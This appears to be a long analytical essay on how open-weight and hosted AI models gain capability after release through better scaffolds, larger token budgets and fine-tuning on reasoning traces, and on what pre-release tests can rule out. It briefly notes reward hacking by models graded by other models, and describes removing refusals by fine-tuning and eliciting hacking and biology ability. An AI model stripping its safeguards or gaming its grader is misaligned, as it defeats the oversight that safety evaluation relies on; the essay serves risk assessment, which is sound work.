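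The improved figure of over 81% allows several attempts, while the 58% allows only one, so the higher figure applies only where the attacker can start again from the same position. A live system may change after a failed attempt or lock the attacker out, which makes most of the cheap methods unavailable. Wei and colleagues compared all their setups in a single study, using methods that a tester could also have used. Anyone who tested only the basic agent would have left a large elicitation gap, but the experiment doesn't show that the model gained anything after its release.

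Larger token budgets also help much stronger models. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm Lyptus Research tested OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex on hacking tasks. It measured the model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was 3.1 hours with a budget of 2 million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with 10 million.

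Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes the study's estimate that the horizon has doubled every 5.7 months across models released since 2024. At that rate, it would take about ten months of new models to go from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. GPT-5.3 Codex made the same gain when it was given five times as many tokens. A tester who stopped at 2 million tokens would have underestimated what the model could do from the start.

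In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) let models released up to November 2025 use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run cost around $10, and none cost more than $60. Irregular, which also tests models, found a similar pattern when it let models take up to 1,000 turns.

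In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain of the same size took more tokens. If a doubling adds 4 points, for example, going from 10 to 50 million tokens adds about 9 points, and gaining another 9 requires raising the budget to 250 million. AISI warned that this pattern may not hold outside cybersecurity, since METR's results suggest that some software engineering tasks don't benefit from such large budgets.

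Some published measurements use deliberately low token budgets. In a later set of tests, AISI capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens and used a simple scaffold, which lowered the measured time horizons. Without the cap, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon.

More time helps with only some tasks. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a test of breaking ciphers, compares Anthropic's Mythos 5 at two hours and sixteen hours per task. With the longer limit, the model solved 47 of the 49 tasks in the first group, up from 42. In a second group, which used weakened versions of ciphers, it solved 164, up from 119. It gained 57 tasks in that group but lost 12 that it had solved with less time. The paper attributes the losses to chance, since each task had only one run. Many of the remaining tasks would need more computation than any practical budget allows.

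*CryptanalysisBench* attributes the gains to having time to build and run attacks, not to new skill at cryptanalysis. That distinction helps explain the model's results, but it doesn't change the model's effective capability. If a model fails only because of the test's time limit, an attacker can give it more time.

A larger token budget can also produce a late gain without any new technique. Suppose $100 per task buys 10 million tokens of an open-weight model's output at release and 50 million a few years later, when computing is cheaper. Tasks that need 50 million tokens then become feasible on the same $100, although neither the model nor the scaffold has changed. The AISI results make this plausible, but AISI varied the number of tokens and did not track the price of running one model over several years.

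### One model in two harnesses

In September 2026, the choice of scaffold made a large difference to the performance of one of the newest models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things.

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI-designed features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compact the record when it gets long. The model's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter.

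Those two scores come from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 98.6% in the Provider Adapter and 62.7% in the other harness, so the harness accounts for about 36 points. With reasoning turned off, the scores were 96.7% and 35.2%. A better scaffold can also save inference compute. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens in the Provider Adapter. Testing at the maximum setting cost about $17,000 with the Provider Adapter and $26,000 with the other harness.

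In a third harness, Astra could run its own code, and it wrote tools for individual games. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that the human players in its tests had no such help.

The comparison took place on one date, when the OpenAI features were already available. It therefore shows how much a tester could have missed by using the Standard harness, not a gain that arose later. The games are also harmless and follow fixed rules, so the 36-point difference can't be applied to tests for dangerous abilities.

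Comparing scores from different harnesses can also exaggerate the difference between models. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including The Next Web's own, misleadingly compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra's comparable score was 62.7%.

### The same model over time

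To measure how much a model has gained since its release, someone has to retest the same weights with methods that appeared later. GPT-4's results on SWE-bench Lite come close to such a test. In SWE-bench, a model has to fix real problems from public software projects, and hidden tests check whether each fix works. The Lite version is an easier subset.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite with an early scaffold based on retrieval, which looks up relevant text and adds it to the prompt. It solved 28.3% with CodeR, the best GPT-4 scaffold on the public leaderboard in August 2024. OpenAI concluded that a risk assessment has to consider enhancements made by people outside the company.

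If both results came from the same version of GPT-4, scaffolding raised the success rate of one set of weights tenfold. But OpenAI doesn't specify the versions, and METR's experiment shows how much performance can differ between them. It is also unclear how much of the increase was a late gain rather than a late discovery, because a competent tester at GPT-4's release might have thought of parts of a better scaffold, such as letting the model run commands and read the results.

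METR found a much smaller gain over roughly the same period, and different starting points probably explain much of the difference. Even METR's simplest scaffold let the model run commands and respond to the output, whereas a basic retrieval scaffold only gives the model more to read. The first few additions to a scaffold may therefore matter far more than later refinements. SWE-bench Lite's problems were also public, so developers could adjust their scaffolds to them, while METR kept its tasks out of its development work.

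Later scores on related benchmarks are difficult to use for this purpose because the model and the scaffold usually change together. In February 2026, the research group Epoch AI made a major upgrade to its scaffold for SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the benchmark, so a rise in scores across that date could come from either the model or the scaffold. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which mentions the upgrade, now rates the benchmark as flawed. The same month, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that newer models may have seen its problems during training. Contamination can't explain a rise in a frozen model's score, since its weights stay the same, but it can make newer models look better than they are.

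AISI's tests with 50 million tokens included some older models, which also gained from the larger budget, but less than the newer ones did. In another comparison, AISI ran seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a simulated 32-step attack. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. At 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest model, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. Even with a 59% improvement, GPT-4o would have completed fewer than three steps, so switching to Opus 4.6 would have helped much more than giving GPT-4o ten times the budget.

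### How much well-trained models leave to add

METR's small gain suggests an objection to the first premise of the argument that models can cross dangerous capability thresholds after evaluation. Developers now train models to reason step by step, use tools and correct their own mistakes. At release, models can already do much of what used to require a clever prompt or scaffold, so outsiders may have little left to add.

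The history of SWE-bench supports this. In August 2024, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified with the best of several public scaffolds that OpenAI tried. In July 2025, SWE-bench announced a score of 65% with mini-SWE-agent, a 100-line scaffold. Some of the increase may come from contamination, but a scaffold that short can't contain much of the skill. SWE-bench now uses mini-SWE-agent to compare models.

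A minimal scaffold can produce a high score and still leave room for a better one. Epoch AI concludes that the scaffold affects scores on SWE-bench Verified as much as the model's raw capabilities do. ARC Prize's results support this. GPT-6 Astra was among the most capable models of its time, yet it gained about 36 points from a different harness because the Standard harness had discarded reasoning that the model could use.

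The objection is therefore strongest when the test before release already includes commands, good memory and a scaffold that suits the model. A later scaffold then has to improve on a competent design, and METR's uncertain 8-point gain may be a fair indication of how much such an improvement adds. If the tester used a poor scaffold, later users can make large gains by correcting its faults. Those gains are mostly late discoveries that the developer could have avoided by testing better.

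Well-trained models may also need less human help to build a scaffold. The model in Wei and colleagues' experiment found improvements to its own scaffold, and Astra wrote its own tools for the games. This makes an expert's scaffold less valuable, as the objection predicts. It also means someone without much skill may reach a level that once required an expert, which would narrow the gap in capability between skilled and unskilled actors even if the best possible score stayed the same.

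The objection is much weaker for inference compute. AISI found that many earlier models soon stopped improving with a larger budget, because they lost track of their work or could not recover from errors, while newer models kept improving. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (December 2026) described a test in which models had to take control of a well-defended simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, with a median of 73.1 million tokens and a cost of $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models had their safeguards switched off and faced no human defenders. AISI thought that better scaffolding or a bigger budget could still improve the results. Better training has made long runs more productive, so a model released now may have more to gain from a larger budget than GPT-4 did.

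## Gains from fine-tuning released weights

When Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 in July 2024, no company had yet released a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1, that September but kept its training method secret. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model of similar ability, and explained its training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Within a few months, anyone could download modified versions of Llama that solved at least half of a set of competition problems that the original models had mostly failed to solve.

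Llama 3.1 is a good example of how much fine-tuning can add to an old model, because the new method clearly came after its release. Testers in July 2024 had no reasoning model whose output they could train it on. They could have tried reinforcement learning, since DeepSeek's algorithm dates from early 2024, but nobody had shown publicly that it could produce this kind of reasoning. Most of the improvement therefore became possible only after release and was not something testers had missed.

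### Training on reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working on a problem, before it answers. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes one about a game in which two players take turns removing one or four counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The task is to count the pile sizes up to 2,024 that let the second player force a win. In the trace, the model works through piles of one, two and three counters, then lists the sizes that favour the second player (2, 5, 7, 10, 12 and so on). It finds that the gaps between them alternate between 3 and 2, turns this pattern into a formula and counts 809 sizes.

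Fine-tuning on reasoning traces works like a model's initial training. It adjusts the weights to make each token in the trace more likely, given the problem and the tokens before it. DeepSeek's training examples averaged about 5,400 tokens, so the model mostly learns to imitate the reasoning, including checks and abandoned attempts. It then writes out its own reasoning on new problems.

This training also makes extra inference compute more useful. On problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, DeepSeek found that R1 solved 61.8% and wrote 8,793 tokens on average, while GPT-4o, which had no such training, solved 24.7% and wrote 711. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, taking GPT-4o's most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem raised its score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, because separate attempts can't build on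 each other. A tester who gave a model without this training a large token budget would therefore have learned little about what it could do with the same budget after fine-tuning.

### A thousand examples

Muennighoff and colleagues looked for the simplest way to turn an ordinary model into a reasoning model. They started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from September 2024. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had one of Google's Gemini models write a reasoning trace for each. They dropped badly formatted questions and any that either of two Qwen models could already solve. From the rest, they chose 1,000 questions covering 50 subjects, favoring those with long traces.

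Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 processors, or about 7 processor-hours. Afterward, the model solved 15 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, up from 8. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics, rose from 49.0% to 56.6%.

A technique called budget forcing raised the two scores a little more, to 56.7% and 59.6%. When the model is about to end its trace, the software blocks the ending and adds the word "Wait", and the model often rechecks its work. In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry" and found the third after the interruption. The benefit levelled off after about six interruptions.

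The thousand examples were chosen from a pool of 59,000. When Muennighoff and colleagues instead picked 1,000 questions from the pool at random, the AIME score reached only 36.7%. Training on all 59,000 took 394 processor-hours and did about as well as training on the chosen thousand. Anyone repeating the work from scratch would have to pay for the whole pool of traces, but the published thousand are now free to download.

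Only about 54% of the chosen traces reached the right answer, so the model was probably learning how to work on a problem more than learning mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that it had acquired the ability to reason in its initial training and that fine-tuning "just activates it". *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion. But DeepSeek trained a Qwen model of the same size on 800,000 examples and reached 72.6% on AIME 2024, so a thousand examples brought out only part of what was possible.

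### Llama before and after

Training a model on the output of a stronger one is called distillation. DeepSeek did this with two Llama models, fine-tuning them on the same 800,000 examples, with most of the material written by R1. About 600,000 of the examples contained reasoning. Together, the examples totaled about 4.3 billion tokens, compared with 14.8 trillion for the initial training of the model R1 was built on.

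The chip company NVIDIA went further in *Llama-Nemotron* (2025). It assembled 33 million examples. About 3.9 million contained reasoning, again mostly written by R1, and the rest had short answers, so that users could turn the reasoning on and off. The table gives NVIDIA's figures for the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, with reasoning turned on for models that have it.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
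|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0 | 10.0 | 25.3 |
| DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B | 50.4 | 40.0 | 49.0 |
| NVIDIA's Nano, 8B | 61.3 | 47.1 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.8 | 6.7 | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek's distilled Llama 70B | 70.0 | 55.0 | 65.2 |
| NVIDIA's Super, 49B | 67.5 | 60.0 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 20.0 | 0.0 | 43.4 |
| NVIDIA's Ultra, 253B | 80.8 | 72.5 | 76.0 |

The number before "B" is the model's weight count in billions. The original Llamas are the versions Meta had already trained to follow instructions. For the three 8B models, the AIME 2025 scores cover only the first 15 problems. GPQA questions have four options, so the original 8B model did no better than guessing.

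The 8B rows are the cleanest comparison because NVIDIA describes no changes to that model's architecture. NVIDIA made Super from Llama 3.3 70B and Ultra from Llama 3.1 405B, and it first removed or shrank parts of both networks to make them run faster. It then restored lost performance with further general training, using 40 billion tokens for Super and 153 billion for Ultra. This training alone raised Ultra's score on MATH500, another mathematics test, from 69.6% to 80.4% before any training on traces. Llama 3.3 is also a weaker example of a late gain than Llama 3.1 because it came out in December 2024, when o1 had already shown that reasoning models were possible.

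Even so, most of Ultra's improvement on AIME depends on reasoning. With reasoning turned off, it scored 20.0% on AIME 2024, the same as the original 405B model. The modified models are also unlikely to have simply seen the problems in training, because their gains were about as large on AIME 2025. That contest took place after all the original Llamas were released, and NVIDIA considers its problems less likely to appear in the training data.

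Fine-tuning for one skill can weaken others. DeepSeek's distilled 8B model followed instructions less reliably than the original (73.4% against 81.8% on one test) and was worse at calling tools (37.8% against 44.3%). A user can keep the original model for tasks it does better, but a hacking agent, for example, needs reasoning and tool use in the same model. NVIDIA included tool-use examples in its training, and Nano scored 63.9% on the tool-calling test.

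### How much came from the teacher

In 2023, researchers disagreed about whether a weak model could acquire real ability by imitating a stronger one. According to *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023), some considered imitation a cheap way to improve small models greatly, while others thought it improved the style of answers but did little for their accuracy. The Llama results favour the first view, at least for problems with checkable answers, because a model can't solve half the problems in a mathematics contest just by imitating a stronger model's style.

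DeepSeek tested how much a 32B Qwen model could improve without training on a stronger model's outputs. The model went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science, learning only from whether its own answers were right. It then scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 and 55.0% on GPQA Diamond. A version trained on R1's outputs (distillation) scored 72.6% and 62.1%. Muennighoff and colleagues list 26.7% and 49.0% for the ordinary Qwen model of that size, so reinforcement learning alone produced a little under half of the improvement from distillation. This is a rough estimate, because the ordinary model had gone through separate fine-tuning and the scores come from different laboratories.

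DeepSeek also chose an older model, Qwen2-Math-7B, because it was released in August 2024, before o1, so its training data could not have included the output of any public reasoning model. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary version. Old weights can therefore improve without help from a newer model, but DeepSeek concluded that distillation works better for small models and takes far less computation.

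The teacher model also limits what distillation can achieve. After training on R1's traces, Ultra scored 66.4% on GPQA Diamond, below R1's own 71.5%. NVIDIA raised Ultra's score to 76.0% only by adding reinforcement learning. The s1 model likewise scored 56.7% on AIME, slightly below its Gemini teacher's 60.0%.

If students tend to end up slightly below their teachers, each better teacher raises the level that old weights can reach, whether or not the people who published them want it. This happened with the s1 project within weeks. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the project's next version replaced the Gemini traces with traces from R1. The share of correct traces rose from 54% to 63%, and Muennighoff and colleagues call the resulting model better.

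The teacher model's developer may be able to limit what others can copy from it. If the model is hosted, the developer can have it refuse dangerous questions or return answers without reasoning traces, which leaves less to train on. The developer has no such control over an open-weight teacher, but an attacker who has one could usually run it directly instead of upgrading an older model. Upgrading old weights therefore matters most when the best models are hosted and their developers reveal enough of the models' reasoning for others to train on.

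### What fine-tuning costs

Chan and colleagues had worried about falling costs before any of these models existed. Several of the methods they surveyed reduce the hardware that fine-tuning needs. The best known is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. If $W$ is a table of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers. LoRA learns two thin tables instead and adds their product:

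$$W' = W + BA$$

If $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, fine-tuning has to learn only 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer. On GPT-3, LoRA trained about 10,000 times fewer weights than full fine-tuning and appeared to do as well. Combining LoRA with quantization, which stores each weight less precisely, cut the memory needed for fine-tuning fifteenfold.

Other methods let people share the cost of training. Groups can train one model together over ordinary internet connections, or they can each fine-tune a copy for one skill and later merge the copies. Chan and colleagues cite work that merged a model trained on a language with a model trained on a task. The merged model could do the task in that language.

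They argued that lower costs would lead more small groups to attempt attacks, using chemical weapons as their example. They accepted that cheaper fine-tuning would help defenders too, but expected the net effect to favour attackers. They thought the argument applied more to the next generation of models, because 2023 models did not seem to help with such weapons.

The 2025 projects varied widely in cost. At an assumed price of $2 per processor-hour, the s1 training run would cost about $14, not counting the traces, so a student could afford it. The reinforcement learning for Ultra took about 140,000 H100-hours, which would cost about $280,000 at the same price and is within reach of a well-funded company or a state. NVIDIA ran it on 576 processors, which would take about ten days with all of them running continuously.

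### Whether the original model sets a ceiling

Larger models scored higher after training on the same examples. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion weights scored 33.8%, 49.1%, 59.1% and 62.1% on GPQA Diamond. Reinforcement learning without a teacher depended even more on the starting model. In DeepSeek's first attempts, models with 32 billion weights or more improved on AIME, but models with 7 and 16 billion did not improve meaningfully and began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Reinforcement learning later succeeded with Qwen2-Math-7B, which suggests that initial training rich in mathematics can partly make up for small size.

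These results show that the starting model matters, but they don't establish where any model's limit is. The 8B Llama reached 50.4% on AIME 2024 with DeepSeek's examples and, within months, 61.3% with NVIDIA's. After fine-tuning, it also outscored the original 405B model, about fifty times its size, on AIME and GPQA Diamond.

Missing knowledge may be a firmer limit, because a model can work out a proof by thinking for longer but can't work out an arbitrary fact it never learned. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) varied how long 14 reasoning models thought, some distilled from R1, and concluded that longer reasoning was not yet effective for tasks that depend heavily on knowledge. DeepSeek's own figures fit this conclusion. R1 shares its initial training with V3, the company's ordinary chat model. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024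 and V3 scored 39.2%, but R1 was only about 5 points ahead on a test of short factual questions. A user can supply missing facts, if they are available, with a search tool or further training texts.

### From mathematics to dangerous tasks

None of these projects tried to make a model better at building weapons or attacking networks, so the evidence on dangerous tasks is indirect. There are signs that the gains spread beyond the skills targeted in training. R1 beat V3 in every subject on a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and DeepSeek was surprised to see improvement in the humanities and social sciences on a similar test. NVIDIA found that training Super on human preferences in conversation also raised almost all its other scores, although the training data did not target mathematics, programming or science. NVIDIA speculated that the training helped the model make better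 use of what it already knew.

The gains vary widely by task, however. R1 outscored V3 by about 41 points on AIME 2024 and 30 points on a test of short programming problems, but by only 7 points on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair. DeepSeek attributes the smaller gain to the time needed to test each attempted repair, which limited its use of reinforcement learning on such tasks. Breaking into a real network is more like repairing software than like a mathematics contest, since it also takes many steps in an unfamiliar system. Higher contest scores alone are therefore weak evidence of greater hacking ability.

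Some skills need specific training data. Early versions of Nano did badly on chemistry questions, and NVIDIA fixed this by adding more chemistry examples. A thousand traces may be enough to start a model reasoning about mathematics, but in NVIDIA's work on programming, performance improved steadily from 25,000 examples to 736,000, with no sign of levelling off. Someone who wanted a model for laboratory work would have to find or produce suitable examples, and a public teacher model may refuse to write them.

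Reinforcement learning can work without examples, but it needs a reliable way to check whether the model succeeded, as repeated attempts do. Success is easier to check in hacking exercises than in laboratory procedures. DeepSeek warns that when another model does the grading, the model being trained may learn to get high grades without doing the task. Reinforcement learning is therefore more likely to produce gains after evaluation in cybersecurity than in biology.

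GPQA Diamond is the benchmark closest to biology and chemistry. Ultra scores 33 points higher on it than the original 405B Llama, and above the roughly 70% scored by experts with doctorates in the relevant fields. But the test is multiple-choice, and a group that wants to make a pathogen also needs materials, practical skill and the ability to notice what has gone wrong. Fine-tuning a model for the dangerous task itself, as OpenAI did before releasing its gpt-oss models, would test for dangerous capability directly.

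### Judging a release by its training compute

In early 2025, participants in an online discussion of open models disagreed about when developers should stop publishing weights. One proposed stopping shortly before models could copy themselves to new machines, acquire resources and adapt without human help. Another replied that this would be too late, because once the newest models could carry out AI research or sustain themselves, people would probably be able to fine-tune and scaffold older open models to do the same. As an example, this participant said that nobody could have turned Llama's 405B model into a reasoning model when Meta released it, but that doing so was extremely cheap after the s1 paper. Because publication is permanent while what users can get out of a model keeps changing, a rule should depend on something that is settled at release.

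The reply suggested two such measures. One is training compute. The other is perplexity, which expresses how well a model predicts text. If $H$ is the model's average surprise at the next token, in bits, then

$$\text{perplexity}=2^{H}$$

A model with an average surprise of 3 bits has a perplexity of 8, meaning it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower values are better for both measures. A developer can calculate both before release, and neither changes when somebody invents a better way to fine-tune the model.

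The Llama results support the first half of this argument, that the 2024 scores were a poor guide to what the same weights could do a year later. They don't show that the conversion took as few resources as the reply claimed, because s1 started from a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. NVIDIA's conversion of the 405B Llama took millions of examples and a large amount of computing, though its goal was also much more ambitious.

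The case for the two measures is weaker. With the same fine-tuning, models that took more compute to train usually perform better, so compute helps to rank models released at about the same time. But it isn't enough for a regulator to decide where to set the limit. Suppose that in July 2024 a regulator had judged the 405B model to be just acceptable and banned anything trained with more compute. If Meta trained both models on the same amount of text, the 8B model took about a fiftieth of the compute and would have passed easily. Within a year, after fine-tuning, it did better on AIME and GPQA than the 405B model. To set a safe limit, the regulator would have had to forecast future training methods, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

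Another weakness of perplexity is that it averages over all kinds of text. Removing every virology paper from the training data would hardly change a model's perplexity, but could make the model much less useful for building a biological weapon.

The first participant objected, more practically, that policymakers would never accept perplexity. They might accept a limit on training compute, the participant said, but it was too late to ban Llama 3. The remaining option was a red line based on capability, with the hope that there would be enough of a buffer between crossing it and AI systems taking control.

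This objection is sound for existing models, since no limit can recall the published copies. It is less convincing for future models, because a developer can still decide not to publish a model trained with more compute, which would give everyone a better starting point for fine-tuning. A compute threshold could also determine which models get closer scrutiny instead of which ones developers may publish. The EU's AI Act already uses compute this way with its presumption at $10^{25}$ operations. Setting the threshold somewhat too high or too low then does less damage, because a model's developer still has to assess its risks before anyone decides on its release.

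## What tests before release can rule out

The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it isn't capable enough to be dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2026) calls this an inability argument. A developer can also make a control argument, that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had dangerous abilities, or an alignment argument, that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. Developers who release a model's weights have to rely mainly on the inability argument, because users can remove the safeguards and retrain a well-behaved model to behave badly.

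An inability argument that is supposed to hold after release has three steps:

1. The tests represent the danger, so a model that could do serious harm would do well on them.
2. The testers elicited the model's abilities at least as well as an attacker could.
3. The model fell short of the threshold by a safety margin large enough to cover later gains.

### Where each step can fail

A low score is evidence of safety only if a dangerous model would have scored high. Suppose tests show that a model can't find mistakes in laboratory procedures. If every attacker would need help with this, the low score rules out much of the risk. But a group that includes an experienced virologist can find its own mistakes and may want the model only for planning or for obtaining materials, so the score rules out very little of the risk from that group.

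Most biology tests also use harmless stand-ins for the real task, since nobody can let a novice make a pathogen to find out whether the model helps. If the stand-in is easier than the real task, the developer may restrict a harmless model. If it is harder, or if the model fails because of something an attacker could change, such as a short time limit, the developer may release a dangerous one.

The second step is difficult because failed attempts set no upper bound on what a model can do. The developer therefore has to argue that its testers tried harder than any attacker would. Testers have some advantages, including expert colleagues, the company's own training tools and a version of the model that doesn't refuse. But they may have only a few weeks, whereas thousands of people can work on an open-weight model for years. If 1,000 groups each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of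 finding a much better setup, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. That group can then publish the setup for others to use.

The third step needs a forecast. In their 2023 survey, Davidson and colleagues proposed that safety policies include a "safety buffer", which would restrict models likely to reach dangerous capability levels through future enhancements. The developer would then have to decide how large to make the buffer.

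### How long a margin lasts

Suppose a developer estimates that its model would reach the threshold if it had been trained with eight times as much compute. In compute-equivalent terms, the model is at one eighth of the threshold. Suppose also that the total gain from new enhancements doubles every six months. The gain is then 2 after six months, 4 after twelve and 8 after eighteen, which is when the model crosses. In general, if the margin is a factor of $m$ and gains double every $d$ months, the model crosses after

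$$t=d\,\log_2 m$$

months. Doubling the margin from 8 to 16 gains the developer only six more months. To keep the model below the threshold for five years, the margin would have to be $2^{10}$, or 1,024. If gains kept doubling, no margin would be large enough for weights that stay public indefinitely. A margin can last only if the gains level off. If enhancements could never improve this model by more than a factor of five, for example, a margin of eight would be permanently safe.

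An elicitation gap at release makes the real margin smaller than the measured one. If the testers missed a gain of 2 that was already available, the real margin is 4, and the model crosses the threshold after twelve months.

Now suppose the developer repeats the tests every six months with the newest methods. The model is at a quarter of the threshold in month 6 and at half in month 12. If the developer hosts the model, it can add safeguards or withdraw the model before month 18. It has to act on the result from month 12, because waiting for a test that shows a crossing could leave a dangerous model in use for up to six months. If the weights are public, the developer can still measure how close the model is to the threshold, but it cannot change the copies people have downloaded.

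Real gains don't arrive this smoothly. Someone re-testing Llama 3.1 in December 2024 could not have trained it on R1's reasoning traces, because DeepSeek didn't publish R1 until January 2025. That training raised the model's scores on competition mathematics severalfold. Re-testing every six months gives good warning of gradual progress but can miss a jump like this until after it has happened.

A margin is also hard to measure in compute-equivalent terms. Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons describes what a person with a basic technical background could do with the model's help. To say that a model is at one eighth of that threshold, the developer would have to know how much training compute a model needs to reach it, before having trained one that does. The compute-equivalent gain from an enhancement also varies by task, so a margin that is large enough for cybersecurity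 might be too small for biology, or the reverse.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI tested the second step thoroughly before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that other developers had estimated the harm from recent open-weight models by measuring how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Because an attacker can retrain the model, the OpenAI team took a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b, the more capable of the two models, and trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a process they called malicious fine-tuning.

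The team imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but who could not have trained a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. To estimate what the most sophisticated attackers could do, the team used OpenAI's most effective reinforcement learning methods. It did not fine-tune the model for AI self-improvement, the other category in OpenAI's framework, because gpt-oss was far from the High level in that category and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

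The first step was to remove the model's refusals by using reinforcement learning to reward it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA held up.

For biology, the team trained the model to use a web browser while it reasoned. The training data included public and internal biology questions, as well as laboratory procedures in which OpenAI's o3 model had planted errors for gpt-oss to find. The team then gave the model four main tests:

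- multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that publications leave out
- questions about errors in laboratory procedures
- long written answers covering the five stages of making a biological threat
- a new troubleshooting test based on 52 procedures that experts had used in the laboratory and that were not available online

The main comparison was with a version of o3 that did not refuse. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High level in both biology and cybersecurity. The team also tested three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but did not fine-tune them.

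The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other three tests. It beat the experts' approximate score on the long answers, which the released version refuses to give, but was worse than experts at finding errors in procedures. It was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, but had a clear lead only on the troubleshooting test. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on these, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

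For cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 hacking exercises and kept the professional-level exercises for the final test. Fine-tuning seemed to raise the score slightly, but the change was within the margin of error, and o3 still scored higher. In five simulated networks, where a model had to carry out a series of steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why fine-tuning helped so little with hacking. Most of the improvement in biology had come from removing refusals and adding the browser, but the original model never refused the hacking exercises. The fine-tuned model did not try the browser in 74% of its attempts, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses in long tasks, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling tools and giving up too soon. The team also trained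 the model on successful solutions from a stronger internal model, and tried a scaffold that proposed several next steps and picked one. None of these methods added more than four percentage points.

The team also estimated how far repeated attempts could go. It used a version of the usual formula that allows for repeated mistakes:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

The attempts are independent if $\alpha$ is 1, but if it is 0.5, 100 attempts are equivalent to only 10 independent ones. With $p$ and $\alpha$ fitted to the data, the model would need about 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-funded attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws on private machines, but so many failures on a live system might attract attention.

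OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either area, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues write that their findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

### What the gpt-oss result covers

The study is good evidence that the elicitation gap was small in August 2025, at least for the methods the team tried. Few attackers could match the budget it assumed, and fewer would have had OpenAI's training methods. If those methods were ahead of what outsiders could use, the study may also cover later gains that come from outsiders catching up.

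The testing left out several things that an attacker could have tried even then. The scaffolds were simple, without the planning and delegation to other copies of the model that earlier research had found useful. The training sets were small, and none of the hacking exercises involved previously unknown flaws in real software. In biology, the team had the model answer each multiple-choice question many times and took the most common answer, which did not help. But this is only one way to use more inference compute, and it does not help with tasks that need a long series of steps.

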